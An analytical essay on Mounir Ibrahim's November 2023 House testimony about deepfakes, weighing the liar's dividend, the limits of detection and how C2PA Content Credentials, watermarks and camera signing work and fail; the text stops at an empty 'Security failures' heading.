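# Mounir Ibrahim's November 2023 House testimony on deepfakes and content provenance

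## The hearing of November 8, 2023 and the witness from Truepic

Mounir Ibrahim, a former American diplomat, is head of public affairs at Truepic, a company that sells tools for authenticating photographs and video. On November 8, 2023, he testified before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives about deepfakes, which are images, videos or audio recordings made or altered with AI so that they look or sound real. He recommended recording where a file came from when a camera or AI system creates it, so that viewers can look up its history later. Nine days earlier, President Biden had issued an executive order on AI that told the Commerce Department to work on the same problem by tracking the origin of authentic material and detecting fakes.

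The Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, Information Technology, and Government Innovation, part of the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, held the hearing under the title "Advances in Deepfake Technology." Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, chaired it, and Gerry Connolly of Virginia was the ranking member, the senior Democrat. According to the official transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Advances in Deepfake Technology* (2024), the hearing lasted about an hour, from 3:41 to 4:43 p.m., and included two opening speeches, four witnesses and five rounds of questions.

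The committee first scheduled the hearing for the morning of October 24, when House Republicans were struggling to choose a speaker. Connolly's spokesperson told Axios that most of the committee's hearings were being postponed for that reason. The witness list also changed. The original notice, the House Oversight Committee's *POSTPONED Advances in Deepfake Technology* (2023), lists Dana Rao, general counsel and chief trust officer of the software company Adobe, and two witnesses who did testify in November. The final notice, the House Oversight Committee's *Advances in Deepfake Technology* (2023), lists Ibrahim but not Rao, and includes a witness added by the Democrats. Neither notice gives a reason for the change. The change made little difference to the remedy proposed, since Adobe and Truepic both belong to the coalition behind the technical standard that Ibrahim recommended. Rao had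 planned to tell members that democratic governments should oppose the stripping of provenance records from files.

Mace raised this remedy in her opening remarks, promising testimony about voluntary standards, from a partnership of technology companies, for embedding a file's history in the file. Connolly gave more attention to detection tools, watermarks and federal research money. Axios reported that in his prepared remarks for October, he had also planned to say that the public needs to know authentication tools are reliable. His November opening did not include that line.

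### The terms

Speakers at the hearing used "deepfake" loosely. Mace applied it to nearly any convincing synthetic face, voice or event, including useful ones in video games and medical research. *Testimony of Sam Gregory* (Gregory, 2023), a written statement, used "deepfake technologies" to cover generative AI for images, video and audio in general. A better name for that wide category is synthetic media, which means any image, video or audio that AI has generated wholly or partly, whether or not anyone means to deceive with it. For example, a cartoon dragon from an image generator is synthetic media but not a deepfake.

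Detection means examining a finished file to judge whether AI generated or altered it. Provenance is the record of how and when someone made the file and what edits followed. A watermark is a visible or hidden signal in the content itself that marks its origin. When Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, asked Ibrahim to explain watermarks, Ibrahim called one "an invisible algorithm" attached to every image a generator produces. This is slightly inaccurate, because the watermark is the signal that one algorithm embeds and another reads.

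The kind of provenance Ibrahim had in mind relies on two standard cryptographic tools. The first is a cryptographic hash, a short string of fixed length, such as 256 bits, that a function computes from a file of any length. Changing one pixel produces a completely different string, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly find a second file that gives the same string. So if a photograph's hash today matches the hash on record, the photograph has not changed. But a hash doesn't identify who computed it, and a forger who alters the picture can compute a new one.

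A digital signature does that. The signer keeps a private key secret and uses it to compute a value from the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check the value, and only the holder of the private key could have produced it. A third party issues a certificate confirming whose key it is. In his oral testimony, Ibrahim mentioned only the hashing. *Written Statement by Mounir Ibrahim* (2023), which he submitted to a Senate forum three weeks after the House hearing, combines hashing with signatures, and the scheme needs both.

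The standard for all this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), formed in 2021. The standard is also called C2PA. Content Credentials are signed provenance records that follow it, and the label that shows these records to viewers has the same name.

### Ibrahim and his company

Ibrahim was a Foreign Service officer from 2009 to 2017, according to his biography in *We Hold These Truths*, the transcript of an event held earlier in 2023 at CSIS, a Washington think tank. He served in Damascus, Istanbul and Bogotá, among other places, and at the US Mission to the United Nations in New York. In his oral testimony, he traced his present work to that career. While at the embassy in Damascus at the start of the Arab Spring, he saw protesters beaten as they tried to film the violence on their phones. Later, as an adviser to two American ambassadors to the UN, he saw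 similar images reach the Security Council and opponents dismiss them as fake.

In *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions*, Ibrahim (2026) recalls arguing eight years earlier that image authentication could help hold Bashar al-Assad, then Syria's president, to account. By 2026 he was Truepic's chief communications officer as well as its head of public affairs, and he had extended the argument to decisions that AI systems make or influence, from insurance claims to drone strikes.

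Truepic has worked on the authenticity of digital content since 2015. Ibrahim told the House members that its business is securing authentic pictures as a smartphone takes them and labelling what AI platforms generate. For authentic pictures, it sells Secure Controlled Capture, a technology that attaches details such as time, date and location when a picture is taken. He said that hundreds of businesses, including Ford and the credit bureau Equifax, used it every day, and that it had been used in 150 countries.

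His later Senate testimony, Ibrahim (2024), in *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams*, gives more detail on what customers want. Equifax, TransUnion and Dun & Bradstreet use the technology to check that companies buying credit reports are genuine. Insurers, including USAA and Jewelers Mutual, use it for claims and underwriting. In most of these cases the customer can presumably tell the other party how to take the photograph, because that party wants a payout or an account. Nobody has that leverage over strangers posting on social media, so commercial success with insurers is only weak evidence that the method would work there.

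Truepic's work in Ukraine is the exception to this commercial pattern. Truepic and Microsoft gave a Ukrainian group, the Anti-Corruption Headquarters, a secure camera for recording damage to cultural sites. Ibrahim said at the CSIS event that these sites were chosen because buildings are inanimate and stand in known places, so documenting them put people at less risk. In his written statement to the Senate forum, he said that more than 600 sites had been documented and that Ukrainian prosecutors had opened at least ten investigations using the images.

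For synthetic media, Truepic had worked with the company Revel.ai and the author Nina Schick on a deepfake video that openly carried Content Credentials. It had also made tools for users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing open AI models, and worked with Qualcomm to build the labelling into a phone chip. By November 2024, Truepic was providing the certificate authority behind the signatures on OpenAI's images, so it vouched for the keys used to sign them.

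Ibrahim was recommending something his employer sells, and he was open about this, giving his title, describing the products and naming customers. He gave less detail about Truepic's role in the coalition. He told the House that Truepic was "a proud member" of C2PA, whereas Ibrahim (2022), a commentary in *Fortune*, and his 2024 Senate testimony both disclose a seat on its steering committee. Any organization may adopt the standard, so Truepic would gain mostly from the capture software, device integration and certificates that wide adoption requires. If agencies followed his suggestion that government use Content Credentials for its own communications, they would become another class of buyer. His commercial interest doesn't make his argument wrong, but agreement from people without such an interest should count for more.

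### The other witnesses

Sam Gregory came closest to offering independent support for provenance. He directs WITNESS, a human rights organization that helps people film abuses and make footage others will trust. He wanted provenance and detection developed together, with privacy protected and with provenance optional for anything people make without AI. But his support is not fully independent. He disclosed in his written statement that WITNESS belongs to C2PA and has co-chaired its task force on threats and harms, but he left these ties out of his five minutes of oral testimony. Two of the four witnesses therefore came from organizations involved in the standard. Gregory said WITNESS had used its position in C2PA to press for the standard to reflect human rights concerns.

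David Doermann was interim chair of the computer science department at the University at Buffalo and had earlier managed research at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, where he oversaw $150 million in funding. *UB AI expert Doermann testifies before Congress on threat of deepfakes* (Nealon, 2023) recounts that he had warned Congress about deepfakes once before, in 2019. In 2023 he thought that finding and removing fakes could no longer solve the problem and that Congress should legislate against misuse. Because Doermann specialized in image analysis, his view helped Ibrahim's case more than anything Ibrahim could have said about detection.

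Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, was the Democrats' witness. In *Testimony of Spencer Overton* (2023), he argues that the harms of deepfakes fall disproportionately on women, communities of color and religious minorities. He told the members that the market alone would not fix these harms.

### The statement and the questions

Ibrahim spoke first. After speaking about Damascus and the UN, he told the members that the liar's dividend, the advantage gained by dismissing real evidence as fake, was among the biggest challenges of generative AI, alongside nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. He argued that government, businesses and individuals now make decisions based on what they see and hear online, and need to know whether it is authentic, edited or synthetic. He conceded that there was "no silver bullet." He then described C2PA's approach of attaching a file's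 history to the file, stressing that the records must be readable across platforms and devices. After describing Truepic's projects, he named Microsoft, Adobe and Stability AI as companies that had launched or promised similar labelling. He closed with suggestions for government on public awareness, legislation and its own use of Content Credentials.

Little of the questioning addressed this. Five of the six members who attended asked questions; the sixth, Nick Langworthy of New York, only introduced Doermann. Mace asked the whole panel two questions, one about protecting women and children from sexual deepfakes and one about gaps in existing law. She gave each witness about twenty seconds to answer the second. Ibrahim answered both times that AI models could mark their output, so that police and others could trace it and take it down. Connolly asked Overton about satire and the First Amendment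 and Doermann about research funding, but he asked Ibrahim nothing.

The next exchange was directly about provenance. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked Doermann whether the law could require AI-made images to carry identification, a location and a time stamp, much as an iPhone photo does. Doermann replied that people already breaking the law would ignore such a rule, and that this kind of data, including camera fingerprints, can be forged. Signed records are meant to address forgery, at least in part, but again nobody asked Ibrahim, whose company makes them.

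Burchett asked the panel how police could tell the age of a person in AI-generated child sexual abuse material. None of the four really answered. Ibrahim talked about watermarks and provenance in the output of AI models, which might show where an image came from but not anyone's age. His answer prompted the follow-up about what a watermark is. Burchett also asked how to prevent such material and whether it should be illegal, and all four agreed that it should.

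Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, spoke last and asked the only question of the afternoon that a member addressed to Ibrahim alone from the start. He wanted to know the difference between detecting deepfakes and authenticating content. Ibrahim explained that detection comes after the fact, whereas authentication happens while the file is being made, "a proactive measure versus a reactive measure." Burlison's time then ran out, and Mace closed the hearing. No one had challenged the central claim of Ibrahim's testimony, mostly because no one had examined it. Members had spent much of the hearing on sexual deepfakes, where, as Gregory had told them, the difference between real and fake often doesn't matter.

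Connolly followed up with Ibrahim in writing after the hearing. His questions to Ibrahim are the only questions for the record listed in the printed hearing's index.

### The record

Mace assured the witnesses that their written statements would "appear in full in the hearing record." But the printed volume, Serial No. 118-74, contains only what people said aloud. It refers readers to the House's online document repository for the written statements and Connolly's questions, so it omits Ibrahim's House statement and any answers he gave to Connolly. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams* (2025), the record of his Senate testimony a year later, prints his prepared statement and his written answers to three senators along with the oral testimony.

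The news site Tech Policy Press also published an independent transcript of the spoken words, Miller (2023), *Transcript*, the day after the hearing. It mostly agrees with the official text, with one substantive difference. In the official text, images from conflict zones were "undermined by countries, critics, and bad actors"; in Miller's they were undermined by "the country's critics and bad actors," which drops governments from the accusation. The official reading is more plausible because Ibrahim had complained at the CSIS event of bad-faith actors in the Security Council, whose members are states.

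*Hearing Wrap Up* (2023), a House Oversight Committee press release, preserves a fragment of what is probably Ibrahim's written House statement. It quotes several sentences of his that he never spoke at the hearing, and its quotation from Gregory matches Gregory's written statement, so the committee was evidently drawing on the written texts. The release misquotes Ibrahim's recommendation of "provenance and watermarking" as "prominence and watermarking." The quoted sentences are starker than anything in his oral testimony. Ibrahim wrote that the "entire informational ecosystem will be at risk" unless common standards for telling authentic from synthetic content are widely adopted. He also cited a forecast, credited in the quoted passage only to "some estimates," that 90 percent of new digital content online would be wholly or partly synthetic within one or two years.

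## Why real images are denied and fakes are hard to detect

Ibrahim's argument for recording a file's origin at its creation depends on two claims, that the existence of convincing fakes makes real evidence easier to dismiss and that detection can't solve this problem. He drew on his experience as a diplomat to support the first claim, while the best support for the second came from the other witnesses.

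### The liar's dividend

In his oral testimony, Ibrahim said that dismissing images like those from Damascus as fake, as he had seen governments do at the UN Security Council, was "highly effective." His *Written Testimony* (Ibrahim 2023) links to a January 2014 news story about the Syrian government calling photographs of alleged mass torture fake. In an interview, Schick dates the first deepfakes online to 2017, years after that story (Wiblin and Harris 2021, *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media*). So Ibrahim's examples show that governments deny real images, but they can't show that AI has made the denials more convincing.

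Two law professors, Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, argued that once people know how easily anyone can fake a video, they are more likely to believe a guilty person who says a real one is fake. They posted their article on deepfakes in 2018, and a law review published it the next year. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact*, credits the article with coining the term "liar's dividend" for this effect, and Ibrahim's written House statement links to the article.

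Schick said in the interview that teaching people to beware of synthetic media risks reducing their trust in authentic media too. *Facing reality?* (2022), a report by the EU police agency Europol, cites experiments suggesting that greater awareness of deepfakes may not make people better at spotting them. If both are right, awareness campaigns could spread doubt without helping people detect fakes. Ibrahim wanted government to raise awareness, so he also needed to give people a way to resolve that doubt.

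Mace's example of the liar's dividend was the laptop of Hunter Biden, son of the president at the time. She called it the "classic case" because many in the media and elsewhere had falsely attributed it to Russian disinformation. The example fits the concept only loosely. People did dismiss genuine material by pointing to a known kind of deception, but they suspected a foreign influence operation rather than AI forgery. A provenance record would not have settled who was behind the material, since a foreign government can leak authentic files. Mace was also blaming journalists and other commentators, whereas the liar in the liar's dividend is usually the person the evidence incriminates.

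The best evidence on whether such denials work comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five survey experiments, with plans registered in advance, on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real scandals involving American politicians. Some then saw a response in which the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation, such as fake news or a deepfake. All five experiments presented scandals in text, to 11,820 people in total, and two also used video, with 3,467 people.

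Schiff and colleagues found that false denials against text raised support for the politician across partisan groups, and by more than apologizing or staying silent did. They were largely ineffective against video. The denials didn't reduce general trust in the media, which counts against the fear that every false denial weakens confidence in everything else. In another experiment, fact-checking could eliminate the politician's gain.

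The video result is awkward for Ibrahim, whose concern was mainly with images and video, but there are two reasons not to rely on it too heavily. First, the experiments were finished by 2023, and video generation has improved a great deal since. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes*, a summary for the Brookings Institution, said only that deepfake claims against video are "currently" less believable. Second, Americans watching an American politician have much more context for judging a video than a diplomat watching anonymous phone footage from a Syrian street. On the other hand, a government that wants a pretext for inaction may not care whether its denial is believable, and authenticated footage wouldn't change its vote.

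Courts provide another test, because defendants caught on video have a motive to call the footage fake. Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher and former litigator, reports that this defense has failed in Washington, D.C., Pennsylvania and California. A committee that advises the federal courts on evidence had been debating since October 2023 whether to amend Rule 901, which governs how parties show that evidence is authentic. In May 2025 it decided that no change was needed yet, citing the courts' existing methods and the few deepfakes they had seen, but it drafted a new rule to keep in reserve. Pfefferkorn has long argued that the existing rules are sufficient, so she isn't a neutral source, but the committee reached much the same view.

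A court can also question whoever filmed the video or kept the file, which someone scrolling through social media can't do. Pfefferkorn lists Myanmar, Gabon, India and Spain as countries where governments or politicians have disputed damaging recordings outside court.

Gregory's evidence comes from disputes like these. In his written statement, he said that when WITNESS analyzes claims about deepfakes, "incidents of the liar's dividend are the most prevalent." Several recent cases involved audio, where voice cloning had become good enough to make the excuse plausible. He cites a case from India in which a politician said that leaked recordings were deepfakes. His statement gives no counts, and WITNESS receives files that someone has already disputed, so its casework can't show how often denial happens or succeeds. The casework does show that by 2023 people were using AI as an excuse in real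 disputes, which Ibrahim's older examples could not show.

### The 90 percent estimate

Ibrahim's written House statement also includes a forecast that 90 percent of new online content would be wholly or partly synthetic within one to two years, a period that ended in November 2025. He left the forecast out of his written statement to the Senate forum but mentioned the liar's dividend there again.

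The 90 percent figure probably goes back to Schick. Europol's report says experts estimate that as much as 90 percent of online content may be synthetic by 2026, citing only her 2020 book on deepfakes. But in April 2021, Schick told Wiblin and Harris that some experts she had talked to expected up to 90 percent of audiovisual content online to be synthetic by the end of the decade. She twice called this a "punchy stat." In *We need to talk about data*, an article for the accountants' institute ICAEW, she put the figure at 90 percent of online video within five to seven years, and said this might be ambitious. Europol's version covers all online content, and Ibrahim's sets an earlier date and includes content that is only partly synthetic.

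Some of the people behind these forecasts had a commercial interest in them, because a high forecast helps to sell both synthetic video and authentication. Schick advises both Truepic and Synthesia, a company that makes AI video, according to *Nina Schick*, a profile from the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Synthesia's chief executive, Riparbelli (2025), recalls in *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon* that he predicted in 2020 that 95 percent of internet content would be AI-generated by 2025. He now says the true share is hard to measure but will get close to 95 percent in the coming years.

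Counts from 2025 and 2026 are well below 90 percent. For written articles, UTS (2026), a page from the University of Technology Sydney, reports a figure of about 52 percent. It comes from Graphite, a company that helps websites rank in search results, which analyzed 65,000 English-language articles published between January 2020 and May 2025 and counted an article as AI-generated if more than half of its content was. Ibrahim's category is wider, since an article with one AI-written paragraph is partly synthetic, and a photograph that a phone has sharpened with AI might be too. The 52 percent figure therefore doesn't strictly refute his estimate, though it's hard to see what evidence would when the category is so broad. The UTS page also gives Europol's forecast as 92 percent, so the number in that forecast is still changing as people repeat it.

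The music streaming service Deezer reports receiving tens of thousands of fully AI-generated tracks a day, but these account for a tiny share of its streams, and most of those streams are fraudulent. Ibrahim was worried about decisions that people base on what they see and hear, so the share of listening is more relevant to his argument than the number of uploads.

I don't think his argument needed the estimate anyway.

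 A few famous fakes are enough to make a denial plausible, even if nearly everything else online is real.

### What detection can and can't do

Doermann, who had started MediFor, DARPA's program for detecting manipulated images, made the main case against relying on detection. When Burlison asked whether AI could tell if a video was a deepfake, Doermann answered, "Not reliably enough," and put the accuracy at "85 percent maybe." He added that whenever researchers release a detector, adversaries can use AI to cover up the traces it looks for. In his written *Statement for the Record* (Doermann, 2023), he called this a race that, in terms of harm, "we will likely never win," though he still wanted work on detection to continue.

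According to Europol's report, people in early deepfake videos didn't blink because the training pictures mostly showed people with their eyes open. This made the videos fairly easy to detect. Developers then added footage of people blinking, and the clue disappeared. One common method of making deepfakes, the generative adversarial network, automates this process. One model generates images, a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones, and the first improves until the second can't. A forger with access to a new detector can train against it in the same way.

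Gregory's estimate was close to Doermann's. In his written statement, he said that even several techniques combined, under the best conditions, are unlikely to exceed 85–90 percent accuracy. Detectors often need an expert to interpret the result, and many don't work across different methods of generation. Gregory also cites a study in which unaided people recognized deepfake speech only 73 percent of the time. Overton told the members that, in initial studies, detectors made more errors on videos showing people of color.

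Doermann also argued that even 99.9 percent accuracy wouldn't be enough for a large platform, because the volume of material makes the false alarm rates "almost prohibitive." Suppose a platform receives 100 million uploads, of which 100,000 are fake. A detector that is right 99.9 percent of the time on both real and fake files would flag 99,900 of the fakes. It would also flag 0.1 percent of the 99.9 million real files, which is another 99,900, so half of its alarms would be false.

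In general, if a share $p$ of files is fake and the detector is right with probability $a$ on both kinds, the share of its flags that are correct is

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)(1-a)}$$

The table applies this to the example and to two cases in which AI-made files are much more common.

| AI-made files per 100 million | Accuracy | AI-made files flagged | Real files flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
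| 100,000 | 99.9% | 99,900 | 99,900 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 85% | 85,000 | 14,985,000 | 0.6% |
| 50 million | 85% | 42,500,000 | 7,500,000 | 85% |
| 90 million | 85% | 76,500,000 | 1,500,000 | 98% |

The false alarm problem depends on fakes being rare. If 90 percent of uploads were synthetic, as in Ibrahim's estimate, almost every flag from an 85 percent accurate detector would be correct. But the flags would be much less useful, because most flagged files would presumably be harmless and the detector can't detect intent to deceive. The unflagged files would be a bigger problem. Out of 100 million uploads, they would include 13.5 million synthetic files and only 8.5 million real ones, so the lack of a flag would be poor evidence that a file was real. Ibrahim's proposal to mark authentic files would make more sense in this case than when fakes are rare.

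The same arithmetic explains how Doermann and Gregory could cite similar accuracy figures and draw different conclusions. Doermann was talking about platforms screening everything, while Gregory was talking about journalists, rights defenders and election officials examining a few files that someone already has reason to doubt. If half of 1,000 suspicious files are fake, a detector that is 85 percent accurate flags 425 of the fakes and 75 of the real files. That result is useful to an investigator who can check it against other evidence. But, as Gregory told the members, the people who most need detection tools and the skills to use them don't have either.

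Public use of unreliable detectors can add to the liar's dividend. Gregory wrote that people's use of online detection tools had increased doubt about real footage and helped others dismiss it. Each of those 75 wrongly flagged files would give someone a technical-looking reason to deny real evidence.

Some methods don't depend on recognizing traces of AI. Doermann pointed out that a partial image search can find the original material behind a manipulated picture. This works well for face swaps because the body often comes from an existing film. Connolly credited Ukraine's quick response, rather than any detector, with debunking the fake video of President Zelensky telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. A president can rebut a fake within hours and expect people to listen, which most victims can't.

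The technology has since moved in the direction Doermann expected. Lyu (2026), in *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025*, writes that AI-generated faces, voices and full-body performances improved that year far beyond what many experts had expected, and that "simply looking harder at pixels will no longer be adequate." Lyu is a computer scientist in the department that Doermann chaired in 2023, so their views are not fully independent. Deezer's experience is more encouraging. Even at the volume it receives, it identifies enough AI music to label it and keep it out of recommendations. But it looks for fully AI-generated tracks, which are probably easier to detect than one altered face in a real video. A mistake about a song also usually does less harm than a mistake about evidence of a war crime.

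Gregory supported provenance, but he told the House that detection would still be necessary for suspected fakes that have no provenance information and for files altered to defeat forensic analysis. Detection is also necessary for real recordings that lack this information. The protesters Ibrahim watched in Damascus were filming a decade before C2PA existed, so if a government calls one of their videos fake today, investigators can only examine the file and look for other evidence of what happened.

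## How marking images at their creation works and where it fails

Ibrahim told Burlison that detection is reactive and authentication is proactive. This distinction depends on timing. Authentication software attaches the time, date and location as the phone creates the file, when these facts are easy to record and not yet much harder to reconstruct. In his written statement of November 29, *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ibrahim (2023) added that a system can be most certain of the data it embeds only at the moment of capture or generation.

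### From the camera to the viewer

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a shelled museum using a phone with C2PA turned on. *Content provenance and authentication for trusted content with C2PA*, a European Broadcasting Union report by Hoffmann, Arcidiacono and colleagues (2025), describes what the software does next.

The phone first writes assertions, which are statements about the file, such as the date, the GPS location and that a camera captured the picture. It computes a hash of the image and of each assertion and bundles these hashes into a claim. It then signs the claim with a private key and adds a certificate identifying the signer, usually the company behind the camera or app rather than the photographer. The assertions, claim and signature form a manifest, which the phone embeds in the file. An outside timestamp service can also certify that the signature existed at a particular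 time, so people can still verify the picture after the certificate expires.

In simplified form, if $H$ is the hash function, $x$ the image and $a_1, \dots, a_n$ the assertions, the claim and its signature are

$$c = \big(H(x), H(a_1), \dots, H(a_n)\big), \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{private key}}(c)$$

Next, the photographer crops the picture. An editing program that supports C2PA writes a second manifest recording the crop, lists the original as an ingredient, and signs the new claim with its own key. A program without C2PA support either drops the manifest or leaves the old one attached to an image it no longer matches.

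The photographer then posts the picture, and the platform makes a compressed copy. Compression changes the image, so the platform has to check the existing manifest, then write and sign another for the copy, to continue the chain. A viewer's software recomputes the hashes, compares them with those in $c$, uses the public key to check $\sigma$, and looks for the signer's certificate on a list of trusted authorities. If everything matches, the viewer can tap an icon and read the history.

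For an AI-generated image, the company running the generator signs the manifest. The assertions name the software and model and give the source type as "trainedAlgorithmicMedia." A company that generates and signs an image on its own servers knows directly how the image was made, so its record can be more reliable than a camera's. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) conclude that a conventional offline camera can't provide the same confidence unless it has secure hardware for signing.

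A valid credential shows that someone with a trusted key signed the record and that the protected parts of the file haven't changed since. It doesn't show that the record is true. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) adds that checking the signature can't reveal events nobody recorded or establish that the scene is true. The phone will also sign a picture of a scene that a photographer staged in front of the museum.

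A broken credential shows that the file or its record has changed since it was signed. The check fails in the same way whether a forger replaced a face or an old program trimmed the border. A missing credential doesn't even show that something changed. The camera may never have made one, the photographer may have turned it off, a platform may have removed it, or the picture may come from an AI model that adds no marks.

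### What Truepic's examples tested

Ibrahim described to the House members a "transparent deepfake", a video of a synthetic Nina Schick that Truepic and the studio Revel.ai released in April 2023. Viewers who moved the cursor over an icon in the corner could see that the video contained AI-generated content, who had made it, and when. Truepic's chief executive, Jeff McGregor, told Hendrix (2023), in *Project Demonstrates Potential of New Transparency Standard for Synthetic Media*, that each file gets its own certificate, which costs a tiny fraction of a penny, and that any later change breaks the signature and makes the icon disappear.

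The icon also needed a compatible video player. McGregor said that players such as YouTube's had not adopted the standard and that no platforms or browser companies were involved in C2PA. Truepic got around this with an embed code that included the compatible display. The project therefore showed that a studio that wanted to be open could sign and label its video, but not whether the label would remain after ordinary sharing.

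Two partnerships followed in October 2023. Truepic and Hugging Face offered a way for anyone using open models to add Content Credentials, though someone making a deceptive image could choose not to use it. Truepic and Qualcomm built signing into the Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 phone chip, inside a protected area called a trusted execution environment. This addresses a weakness that *Signing Right Away* (2025) identifies in C2PA software on ordinary devices: the software can sign the pixels it receives but can't verify that they came from the camera's sensor. Ibrahim's Senate statement describes what both partnerships make possible but gives no figures for their use.

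Project Providence, the Ukraine project, has the most concrete results: over 600 documented sites and, by the Anti-Corruption Headquarters' own account, at least 10 legal investigations. These results are good evidence that people can use the system in a war and that officials will accept its pictures, but weaker evidence that the credentials made a difference. Prosecutors might have opened the same investigations with ordinary photographs, and opening an investigation doesn't test whether the evidence survives a challenge in court. The project also relied on trained teams with a special camera, while the Damascus protesters had only their own phones.

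### Why not just use watermarks?

Ibrahim recommended watermarks to House members as a way for police to trace AI images, but argued in his Senate statement that watermarks alone would not be enough. A watermark can work very well while only one platform has the decoder, the program that reads it, but other platforms can't read the mark when the image reaches them. If the platform publishes the decoder, bad actors can use it to add or remove marks, which brings back the liar's dividend. A shared open standard avoids this problem because anyone can check a signature with the public key but can't use that key to forge one.

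The weakness of Content Credentials is that they are easier to lose. The table compares the three methods.

| Method | When it happens | After a platform re-encodes the file | Files it can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | After someone has made the file | Traces of AI may be weaker | Any file |
| Watermark | Usually at creation | The mark often survives | Files from systems that add the mark |
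| Content Credentials | At creation and at each edit | The record is usually lost or no longer matches | Files from devices and programs that support C2PA |

Young and colleagues propose combining manifests with watermarks. The watermark would contain an identification number pointing to a stored copy of the manifest, so that software could find a picture's history even after a platform had stripped the manifest from the file. They examined 60 combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and a third method, fingerprinting, which looks for similar files in a database. Only 20 gave high confidence, and all required the file's hash to match the one in the manifest. Since compression changes the hash, the watermark can lead a viewer to the history of a compressed picture but can't prove that the picture is unaltered. Young and colleagues also share Ibrahim's concern about public decoders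 and recommend extra safeguards before anyone releases one.

Ibrahim acknowledged problems with his preferred method too. In the Senate statement, he wrote that most social media platforms strip data from uploads, that edits could accidentally break the record unless the method was widely adopted, and that Content Credentials are "not instant indicators of truth or falsehood." He compared them to nutrition labels, which people have to learn to read, and thought that teaching people to read the credentials might be harder than getting them adopted.

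### Missing records and the right not to have one

According to the House Oversight Committee's transcript, Timmons suggested to Doermann that a video without the kind of metadata found in an iPhone photo would be malicious, and asked whether AI could find and delete such videos automatically. Doermann agreed in theory. But in addition to his objections about forgery and wrongdoers, he said that enforcement would mean forcing individuals to mark their content.

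How suspicious a missing credential is depends on how many real files have one. Suppose that a share $s$ of authentic files reach viewers with a valid credential and that no fakes do. A missing credential then multiplies the odds that a file is fake by

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

Suppose a file is as likely to be fake as real before anyone checks for a credential. If 1 percent of authentic files carry credentials, a missing credential raises the probability that the file is fake from 50 to only 50.3 percent. If 90 percent carry them, the probability rises to 91 percent. Timmons's rule would therefore have been useless in 2023, when few files had credentials, but it would become more tempting as Ibrahim's proposal succeeded. Even at 90 percent adoption, automatically deleting files without credentials would remove one authentic file in ten, and many of those would probably come from people with old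 phones or good reasons to leave no record.

Doermann's point about wrongdoers is a stronger objection to marking AI output than to marking authentic photographs. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) notes that schemes that depend on AI companies' cooperation fail when people run open-source tools on their own computers. But a photographer who wants people to believe a picture has a reason to sign it, regardless of what forgers do. Doermann's point about forgery applies to both kinds of marking. Anyone can edit the unsigned metadata in Timmons's example, while forging a signed record requires access to a trusted key or a flaw in the system.

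Gregory supported provenance on conditions that rule out Timmons's approach. In his written statement, published by the House Oversight Committee, he wanted the record to explain how people made something without identifying them. He thought a law might require disclosure of AI use in very specific cases, but that provenance for anything made without AI should always be opt-in. He also wanted people to be able to remove sensitive details, since some, such as survivors of domestic violence, need anonymity. He warned against an "implied falsehood" effect, in which people distrust a citizen journalist who can't safely use these tools but believe a foreign state broadcaster that does.

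Ibrahim agreed with Gregory that Content Credentials should be opt-in. He said in his Senate statement that they should not be the default for authentic captures and that creators should control what information they include. Both men therefore favored a system in which many honest people would have no credential, but neither could ensure that viewers would treat those people's pictures fairly.

### Support in cameras and on platforms

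Camera makers have done much of what Ibrahim hoped for. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) dates the first consumer camera with Content Credentials, Leica's M11-P, to October 2023, the month before the hearing. Young and colleagues list Google's Pixel 10 phone and models from Nikon and Canon among later ones. Video is further behind in some products. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* supported only still images as of December 2026, though it can also check whether the subject was a real three-dimensional object or a flat image on a screen.

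Apple (2026) introduced its own system, Reference Image, on the iPhone 18 Pro in September. If the user opts in, the main camera's sensor signs the pixels before the phone's operating system can change them. Apple's servers later turn the signed data into a viewable picture, and timestamps establish the earliest and latest times it could have been taken. Apple criticizes C2PA-based systems for attaching records after capture, for being vulnerable at every step in the editing chain, and for risking tying a picture to a particular device or person.

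Apple is promoting its own product, but Gregory (2026), whom Apple briefed before the launch, largely agrees about its strengths in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* He calls it the most reliable capture method yet for ensuring that a photo shows reality, and he likes that it doesn't need location data or link a picture's credibility to the photographer's identity. The feature comes close to what Gregory asked Congress for in 2023, but it complicates Ibrahim's argument that a single interoperable standard was critical, because one of the world's largest phone makers now has a separate system.

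Platforms have changed more slowly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file still strip its credentials. Young and colleagues find that the platforms that do display provenance have taken "vastly different approaches," which makes the information hard for viewers to understand. After McGregor said that no platforms were involved, TikTok took a seat on C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). Its membership doesn't guarantee that credentials will survive an upload.

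*On-Device Watermarking* (2025) makes the harsher criticism that C2PA alone is only a minor improvement over checking whether the website hosting a picture is trustworthy. This seems right for a photograph on a news organization's own site. A credential is more useful once the photograph leaves that site, but that is also when the credential is most likely to be lost.

### Security failures

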